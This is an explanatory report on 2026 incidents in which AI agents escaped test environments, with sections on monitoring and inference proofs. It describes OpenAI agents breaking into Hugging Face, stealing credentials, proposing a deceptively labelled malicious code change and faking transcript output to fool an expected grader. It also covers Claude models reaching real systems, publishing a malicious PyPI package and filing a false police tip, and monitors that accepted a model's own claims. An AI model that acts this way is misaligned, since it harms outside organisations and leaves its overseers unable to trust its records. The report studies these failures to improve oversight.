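Hugging Face uses an AI model to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that correlating several of them revealed the break-in. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the agents' early scouting produced only low-confidence signs, each too weak to escalate by itself. Hugging Face had weaker clues than OpenAI, but it had a system for comparing them. The attack still spread over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

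Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, which lists about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, or an average of about 160 actions an hour.

The reconstruction drew on two sets of logs. One came from Hugging Face's platform, including the machines that process datasets. The other was the agents' own, stored on a machine outside both companies that the agents had taken over and used as their base. A customer of a cloud provider was renting that machine. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs while it was working to stop the attack. It could then match a command in the agents' log with its effect in the platform's log, which is stronger evidence than either log alone. Retrieving the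 agents' logs depended on luck, since Hugging Face had no control over how long the outside machine would keep its files.

Hugging Face used AI models for much of the log analysis. It ran them over the full log and within hours had a timeline, a list of affected credentials and a separation of real damage from decoys, which it would normally expect to take days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Tom's Hardware identifies them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

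The material was hard to interpret even with help. SANS describes events mixed with the agents' monologues and test code that looked like real attack tools.

Hugging Face recovered only part of the agents' logs and deciphered most, but not all, of the material the agents had encrypted. When it first announced the break-in, it did not know which model was behind it, and it had to correct its account as it learned more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists later changes to the reported length of the attack, the description of the datasets and the identity of a third party. Investigators who publish early will need to make such corrections, and readers can judge the investigation better if the corrections are marked.

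Hugging Face also couldn't reliably determine motive from its logs. The company inferred that "the agent" wanted to steal the answers to its test. Adrien Carreira, one of the investigators, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. Both statements describe a single attacker with a simple aim, which didn't match the agents' transcripts that only OpenAI had.

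### What outside investigators found in the transcripts

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

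Many of the agents already knew how to produce the answers to their tests. They were looking for information about the grader because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test actually made no such check. Hugging Face would have seen much the same commands whether the agents were trying to steal answers or learn about the grader. Only the agents' written reasoning distinguished the two, and it is imperfect evidence.

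The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. They estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. To link messages to agents, they searched the transcripts for the action that had written each message. They did this for a random sample of 100 messages, and the results indicated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant traffic. A separate login for each agent and a timestamp on every action would have made much of this work unnecessary.

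No one could have read the transcripts in full. Many ran to millions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If they averaged two million tokens, 1,300 transcripts would hold about two billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them. Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free.

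One of these AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-looking description, and the analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, though they found no specific case of it lying. Using AI to read the transcripts made the investigation possible, but it left the investigators less sure of their findings than they would have been in a smaller case. Anthropic would have the same problem on a larger scale with its own transcripts.

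### Transcripts that agents had altered

Because the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, they worked on ways to falsify them. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain results an agent had faked. In one, the agent appears to ask the computer to display "REAL", but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST". All the faked results the investigators found were small, obvious tests like this one. More skilful fakes would have been harder to detect, so the true number may be higher.

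OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors, but Wijk and colleagues found faked results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two statements may refer to different logs, or OpenAI may mean that its system accurately stored whatever the agent's computer returned, including any faked results.

The agents were trying to fool a program and showed little interest in deceiving people. An agent that believes its score depends on an audit trail has a reason to tamper with it. These agents did not try to falsify their written reasoning, apparently because they assumed the grader would not read it. If they had expected the grader to read it, investigators might have had much less evidence.

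The record also had gaps because resets of the agents' computers had erased parts of many transcripts and some messages had travelled through outside services. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control over the surrounding systems to edit or delete it. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had done so, but could not rule it out.

The researchers also saw only what OpenAI gave them. For their first two visits they had 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack, and they received the fuller set after pointing out the limits of the first. They had much better access than California's regulators got from Cruise, and they took no payment. But OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the May sighting, and excluded its safeguards and its own investigation from the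 review. The evidence for what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI, which says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had AI systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. These monitors covered most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not the tests in this incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, but it is believable because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

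OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system, which works in stages. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they find something suspicious, more powerful AI systems examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, the teams on call are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt them.

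The more important change is that responders must now show an alert is false before letting a run continue. On 27 June, they understood where the alert came from and let the run continue. They could not have shown that the alert was false, because an agent really was doing what it indicated. Much still depends on how staff interpret the rule. Someone could call an alert a false positive because hacking is normal in a hacking test, and the outcome would be the same as in June.

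OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, or about 200 hours of chip time for every 1,000 spent running a monitored model. In August the monitoring requirement covered only training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by the newer Astra models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing this represents, and that it does not plan to charge customers for the monitoring. A company with a tighter budget or closer rivals might be tempted to monitor less.

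OpenAI is setting a common minimum for what every research environment records about accounts, networks and administrative actions. It is also adding sensors to the machines and planting decoys that should trigger an alert if an agent touches them. Nobody compared events from different teams in June and July, and the common minimum makes that easier to do.

OpenAI is writing incident-response rules that specify which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents. The rules will also name the teams that must take part, who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. If they had applied on 5 July, the person who approved the restart two days later would at least have been identifiable, and might have asked whether anyone had seen this behaviour before.

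### The next escape, in September

OpenAI soon used the new system. On 20 September an internal research model gained limited access to the internet despite the added isolation. Monitoring detected it, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026). The report puts the pause at 11 days, so it must have begun on the day of the incident. In the spring and summer, by contrast, testing and training had continued for weeks while agents repeatedly reached the internet.

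OpenAI described its current safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of their own isolation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI has expanded monitoring to all internal uses of models with tools.

A central system called Control Room tracks running jobs and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The software that runs the models enforces the order, so researchers do not have to build a way to stop the model into each project. If Control Room fails, output from the most advanced research models also stops. This resembles the UN rule that a car may not start driving itself unless its recorder is working.

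The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop. On 19 July the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. A faster switch would have saved little of that time unless someone had understood the alert sooner. In August, OpenAI still left the decision to pause a run to the staff on call. By November it had automated that step for one kind of breach. If monitoring finds that a model has broken through its restrictions and reached the live internet, the system notifies the security team and pauses the related runs, according to 凤凰网.

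## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It found that its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The earliest case dated from January, and nobody had noticed any of them before the search, although Anthropic had kept the transcripts.

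### Three searches

Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran. For most tests, it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling works well for finding common problems but often misses rare ones. The incidents Anthropic found in July came from six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. The reviewing software would still have had to recognise the problem in any of those runs that were sampled.

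| When | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 July | 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests | Three incidents, the earliest from April |
| August | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| By 9 September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | The same four incidents, and nothing as severe |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff found signs of internet access on the first day of the July search, stopped all cybersecurity tests, and identified the three incidents the next day. On 27 July they notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything, so without the archive these break-ins might never have been discovered.

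The search was also incomplete. Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and had many transcripts, so it relied on AI agents to search them. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains. An agent chooses which files to open, so a report of no further incidents covers only those files. If staff had compared a full list of test runs with the runs searched, they could have spotted the gap in July, much as a server inventory could have exposed the server Knight Capital missed.

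Staff came across the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the outside evaluator that had also examined OpenAI's incident. Preparing for METR's review therefore improved the search before METR had read the files.

### Seventy-seven years of reading

For its third search, Anthropic stopped trying to guess which tests might have had internet access and included every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities. It also included training runs, logs from agents working under other agents, and many tests unrelated to hacking. A person spending one minute on each of the 481 million transcripts would need about 4,000 working years of 2,000 hours each.

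The first stage of the search filtered the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses, which excluded about 98% of them. In the second stage, Claude reviewed the remaining 9.2 million. A person spending one minute on each would need about 153,000 hours, or 77 working years.

A minute is far too short to read the transcripts from the four incidents. The runs behind them each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the one discussed at greatest length contains about 1,880 actions. At ten seconds per action, reading it would take more than five hours.

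The search found the four known incidents again, which is limited evidence that it worked. If each incident was equally hard to find, a search that missed 30% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24). All four also came from tests that one company built, and Anthropic knew about them before it designed the search, so finding them is little evidence of how well the search would find a different kind of failure. For example, an agent that corrupted files on an internal machine might leave no web address for the first stage to pick up.

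### The false tip to the police

A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

In one case from July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune, Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

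Anthropic spent part of those two months searching its archive for break-ins. Its September statement that it had found nothing else as severe is compatible with the October report, since a false tip does less damage than breaking into a company's database. But the two reports show that what a search finds depends on what it looks for. When a test is supposed to have internet access, a web address in the transcript doesn't indicate a problem, and filling in a form looks much like ordinary browsing. To recognise the tip as a problem, a reader has to know that it was false and that it went to the real police.

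Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents this kind of harm during those tests even if nobody reads the transcripts. Anthropic believes that cutting the tests off from the internet, as intended, would also have prevented the four earlier incidents. Checking the network settings before the first run would have helped the victims more than any later search.

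### What a model says it believes

A transcript is good evidence of what a model did, because it contains the commands the model sent and the responses it received. It is much weaker evidence of why the model did it, because models do not write down everything that affects their choices, and what they do write can be a justification for a step they were already likely to take.

Anthropic's first account of the incidents relied heavily on the models' own explanations. The tests were hacking exercises in which a model had to find hidden information on a fictional company's machines. The instructions stated that there was no internet access. Because the models kept describing what they found online as part of a simulation, Anthropic concluded in July that they had believed it was. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's values.

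Anthropic withdrew that claim in September, writing that it should not have made such strong statements about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package. At action 81 of the transcript, the model wrote that the site's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet". At action 82, it reasoned that publishing there would be a real attack and therefore wrong, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

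To test whether the evidence was ambiguous, Anthropic showed each response the model had received to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies classified 79% of the responses as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated this in only three cases, or about 1%. The model could evidently identify the signs when shown a response on its own, but not while it was working on the task.

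Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and questioned the model to learn what it was thinking, but its answers changed with the wording of the questions. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when told that its answer was a private note that the operators would not read. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company whose name closely matched the fictional one. When asked whether it was authorised to do so, it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had authorised it and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission.

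An investigator who asked only the first question would have got the wrong impression. This can also happen with human witnesses, but an accident investigator can't restore a witness to an earlier state and try a different question.

### Resampling: running the moment again

Resampling uses that ability to rewind to test explanations of a model's actions. Researchers cut a transcript off just before the action they want to explain, change one thing in it, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it takes the same action. If the proposed explanation is right, removing the supposed cause should change the count.

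If Mythos 5 published the package because it believed the internet around it was fake, evidence that the internet was real should have made the model stop. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic compared two possible causes: that the model thought its target was fake, and that it thought it had permission.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Replays in which it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
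| Mythos 5 | Signs that the site was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | About 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

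With signs that the site was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it carried on about as often as before. The July explanation therefore doesn't hold when the model only suspects that the target is real. It does hold when the model is certain, because an explicit statement that the target was real stopped the attack by its original route, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated place to publish instead. Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it had permission, and whether the target was real made no difference.

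Anthropic also resampled a run in which an unreleased research model had broken into a company's system, recognised that the company was real, and stopped. In July, Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about its newer models. But when it replayed that moment, the model stopped within the next ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original transcript was accurate, but it could not show that stopping was rare, because it recorded only one of the many ways the run might have gone.

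The 5.5% chance of stopping is more reassuring if it applies independently to each stretch of ten actions, because the model would then stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If a model that carries on once tends to keep carrying on, it might never stop. Anthropic could not determine which is the case.

The method has limitations. The replays start partway through a run, so the model may continue misbehaving because the transcript already shows it doing so. In one test, a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's turn, but in 40% when it came three turns earlier. In longer replays, another Claude model simulates responses from the outside world. AI graders judge most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check all of those judgements by hand.

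Resampling requires the model as well as its transcript, so an operator that deletes or alters old versions of the model cannot test an explanation later. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can look for a different reading of it. It has kept its other transcripts private to protect the organisations involved. Outsiders can rerun the model under the original conditions only if Anthropic gives them access.

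### A monitor that took the model's word

Anthropic tested whether its monitoring would have caught the three incidents it found in July. One monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness in internal transcripts after the fact, and a second filter checks what it flags. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

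Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would not fix monitoring in general. The same monitor caught the research model's break-in only because that model had written that it was causing harm, and its commands and their results alone raised no alarm. A cautious operator could have the monitor read each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either reading raised a concern. This would use more computing and produce more false alarms.

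The AI analysts that examined OpenAI's transcripts had a similar weakness, which could also have affected Anthropic's largest search, in which one Claude model judged the work of others. That search found the Mythos 5 run again, which is some evidence that it was reliable.

Anthropic reports better results from a newer monitor that works during a run. When it detects a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, it reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, but this was a fairly easy test because Anthropic built the monitor after studying them.

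Someone still has to act on the alerts. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flaws in the exercises used to train its models as false positives, which left the flawed exercises in use for longer. It was producing new exercises faster than its staff could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises then in use for problems ranging from broken tasks to ways of cheating. The company is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. Similarly, on 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to its source and let the run continue.

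### What METR could see

METR's agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents is broader than its agreement for the six-day review at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight-week investigation, to provide transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information.

In a separate project, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

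Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment and office space (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, who have legal authority, METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

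METR has already used this access to correct the public account. In August, Anthropic published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. Without the private version, an outsider could not have known how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

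METR had also pressed Anthropic over an earlier risk report, from February. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of that report and expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines anticipated in the second version.

### The missing evidence

On 5 November, METR published its findings on the speed of research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI. But according to the notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

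Redaction on this scale is avoidable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Readers can check part of the argument that the rate of progress has doubled. There, METR measured growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index that combines many test results. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 times, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times, so METR's confidence in a figure near two rests partly on evidence that readers can't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

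The two arrangements seem to have had different redaction terms. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, under the terms announced in October, Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require cuts only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. The assessment began two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. The amount Anthropic removes from METR's next report will be better evidence of how the new terms work.

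Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that on 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full report or an explanation of each cut. A week later White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused on the grounds that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

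Safety is a legitimate reason for redaction. If the evidence shows which methods speed up AI research, publishing it could help every other developer go faster, including those that take fewer precautions. Companies might also refuse to give evaluators access if they expected their secrets to be revealed. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all.

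These arguments are much stronger against publication than against showing the evidence to a few people in confidence. Byrne makes this point, and adds that Anthropic's reasoning reinforces concerns that AI companies are putting competition ahead of public safety. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full report too, by subpoena if necessary. But each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and members of a parliamentary committee would need expert help to judge data about training runs. A second group of evaluators, under the same confidentiality terms as METR, could check METR's reasoning with less risk.

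METR could also publish a hash of the complete report now, so that anyone who obtained the full text in a few years could confirm it was the version METR wrote in November 2026.

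## Proving which model produced an answer

A hash can identify a set of weights, but customers still have to trust that those weights produced the answer they received. The provider can give them better evidence by supplying a cryptographic proof, letting someone rerun the computation, or using hardware that reports what it ran.

FlashProve is the most advanced public attempt at a cryptographic proof for a very large model. Anthropic released it as a free research prototype in November 2026, with co-authors at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how such a proof could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, or an attacker who tampers with the reply.

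### How FlashProve works

FlashProve produces zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. FlashProve proves that a model with a particular set of weights, given a particular text, produces a particular next token. The provider is the prover and the customer is the verifier.

| Step | What happens | Time in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The provider encodes the weights and publishes a short fingerprint of them | About 39 minutes, once per model |
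| Run | The provider answers the request in the usual way | The usual time |
| Prove | Separate hardware repeats the computation, records its steps and turns the record into a proof | 223 seconds for 24 requests |
| Verify | The customer's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the request and the reply | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

The fingerprint is called a commitment because the provider cannot later use it to prove an answer that came from different weights. The customer never receives the weights. The proof also hides the intermediate values, but not the model's design, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), which draws on the technical report.

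It may seem odd that an ordinary processor can check in seconds what took a powerful chip much longer to prove. A simpler check than FlashProve's shows how random numbers make this possible. Most of a language model's work is multiplying grids of numbers. Suppose the weights are a grid with rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the inputs a grid with rows (1, 5) and (2, 3). Their product has rows (4, 13) and (11, 27), but a dishonest prover claims that the last number is 28. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7, and uses them to combine the columns of each grid:

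- **Inputs:** 1 × 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, and 2 × 3 + 3 × 7 = 27.
- **Weights applied to those results:** 2 × 38 + 1 × 27 = 103, and 3 × 38 + 4 × 27 = 222.
- **Claimed product:** 4 × 3 + 13 × 7 = 103, and 11 × 3 + 28 × 7 = 229.

The last two lines should match, but 222 and 229 differ, so the claim is false. The check would have missed this if the second random number had been 0, which is very unlikely when the verifier chooses from an enormous range. Fully multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 grids takes about 69 billion small multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million.

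The verifier in this example still has to see the weights. In FlashProve, the prover instead encodes the weights and the record of the run, then reveals only a few randomly chosen parts of the encoded data, mixed with random numbers that hide the original values. A false step corrupts much of the encoded data, so checking a few parts can expose it. A hash of the prover's earlier commitments determines which parts it must reveal, so it cannot choose parts that would hide a false step.

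### Speed and cost

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. The model is a "mixture of experts," which means it uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 17 billion. FlashProve proves only the computation that used those weights, and also checks that the model selected the right ones.

FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and each proof takes up about 19 MB (Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). That speed counts every token in the request, but in the main test each proof checked only one token of the reply. The figure comes from a batch of 24 requests with 1,024 tokens each, which took 223 seconds, so the chip checked one reply token about every nine seconds.

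FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply. This took no measurable extra time and ran at about 39 reply tokens a second. However, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that this check is looser than testing whether each token was the model's top choice.

Proving took 72 times as much GPU time as the stage of ordinary inference in which a model reads its prompt, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. A company that uses 1,000 chips for that stage would need at least 72,000 more to prove every request, but only about 72 more to prove one request in a thousand. Larger batches would not help much. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that batches of 64 raised the speed to only 123 tokens a second, and that the project considers them unreliable on chips with 80 GB of memory.

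Even so, this is much faster than before. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. That proof took up 93.6 GB and needed 17.7 hours to verify. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, because the earlier system ran on a small desktop machine and proved a somewhat different task. In a talk at FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen described how, over two years, several groups had narrowed the gap between proving and running a model. FAR.AI considers real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

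### What FlashProve does not check

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 750 English words, but many of the transcripts from OpenAI's July incident were millions of tokens long. One commitment also covers at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24, because each proof uses up a little of the randomness that hides the weights.

Language models usually choose at random among several likely next tokens, and FlashProve does not check that choice. Solberg adds that a reply still passes if the provider cuts it short. A provider could therefore drop a warning from the end of an answer and still supply a valid proof.

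A more basic objection is that FlashProve proves the answers of a modified model. Such proof systems work with whole numbers, but AI companies run their models with floating-point numbers, which store a limited number of digits and a scale. Anthropic therefore converted Maverick into a whole-number version. On two sets of text, that version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, argues that an honest provider running the ordinary model will sometimes be unable to prove its answer. The provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number version, if customers accept a slightly different model.

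FlashProve's proof also arrives after the answer, so a customer may act on a reply that an attacker has altered before the check fails. The customer can avoid this by waiting for the proof before using the answer, but a proof cannot recover information that has already leaked.

Anthropic and its co-authors proved the main security properties of the protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. They warn that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might not match. They supply a slow verifier written in Lean as a reference, and it agreed with the fast one on every test proof. A fault in the verifier would matter most, because it could accept a false proof. The prover has no such machine-checked backing, but a fault in it is more likely to make honest proofs fail or leak information about the weights.

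A valid proof shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is correct or safe. OpenAI's agents could have supplied a valid proof for every command they used to break into Hugging Face, because the declared models did produce those commands.

### Where a proof of origin would help

An outside evaluator could use FlashProve to confirm that customers get the model it tested. This would improve safety testing, because a good test result may not apply to a different model that the company serves later. A proof could also have exposed the text that xAI's software added to Grok's instructions in July 2025. If xAI had committed to Grok's weights and published its full prompt, a proof that Grok's replies followed from that prompt would probably have failed because of the added text. But this check works only when the verifier can see the whole prompt, and most companies keep theirs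 secret.

Anthropic also suggests proving that a search took place. Before releasing a software update, a company could prove that a named model had used a million tokens looking for flaws and found none. At 39 tokens a second, one chip would need about seven hours to prove this. The software could still have flaws, and a model limited to 1,024 tokens could read only small pieces of the program at once.

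Governments might also want to confirm that a company is using its chips to serve existing models rather than to train stronger ones. Inference proofs can show that the declared work took place but, as 孙 notes, not that the company did nothing else.

### Other proof systems

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers some of what FlashProve leaves out. It proves a whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stopped. The customer contributes to the random numbers, so the provider can't keep drawing until it gets a reply it likes. Proving a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion weights took Sable 92.5 seconds on one chip and cost about 6.4 cents. Proving took about 50 times as long as running the model.

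But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Solberg intends the system for open models. Each proof is also about 140 MB, too large to send with every answer. The provider has to serve Sable's whole-number version of the model, whose top choice matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, the whole-number versions scored up to 1.7 percentage points lower than the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

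noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes early results from Attestable, a start-up that raised $20 million in August. Attestable's system handles about 16,000 tokens but also relies on whole-number arithmetic.

### Running the computation again

Re-execution means running the same computation again and comparing the results. Checking an answer this way takes about as much computation as producing it, whereas a FlashProve proof takes at least 70 times as much. But the checker needs the weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used. Song points out that an ordinary customer of a closed model has none of these. Re-execution therefore suits open models, or an auditor with confidential access, such as METR's team at Anthropic.

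Even an honest provider may get a slightly different result when it repeats a computation, because a floating-point sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Near ±65,504, this format can store only multiples of 32, so the computer rounds −65,503 to −65,504.

| Order of addition | First result | Final result |
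|---|---|---|
| (65,504 + −65,504) + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) | −65,504, after rounding | 0 |

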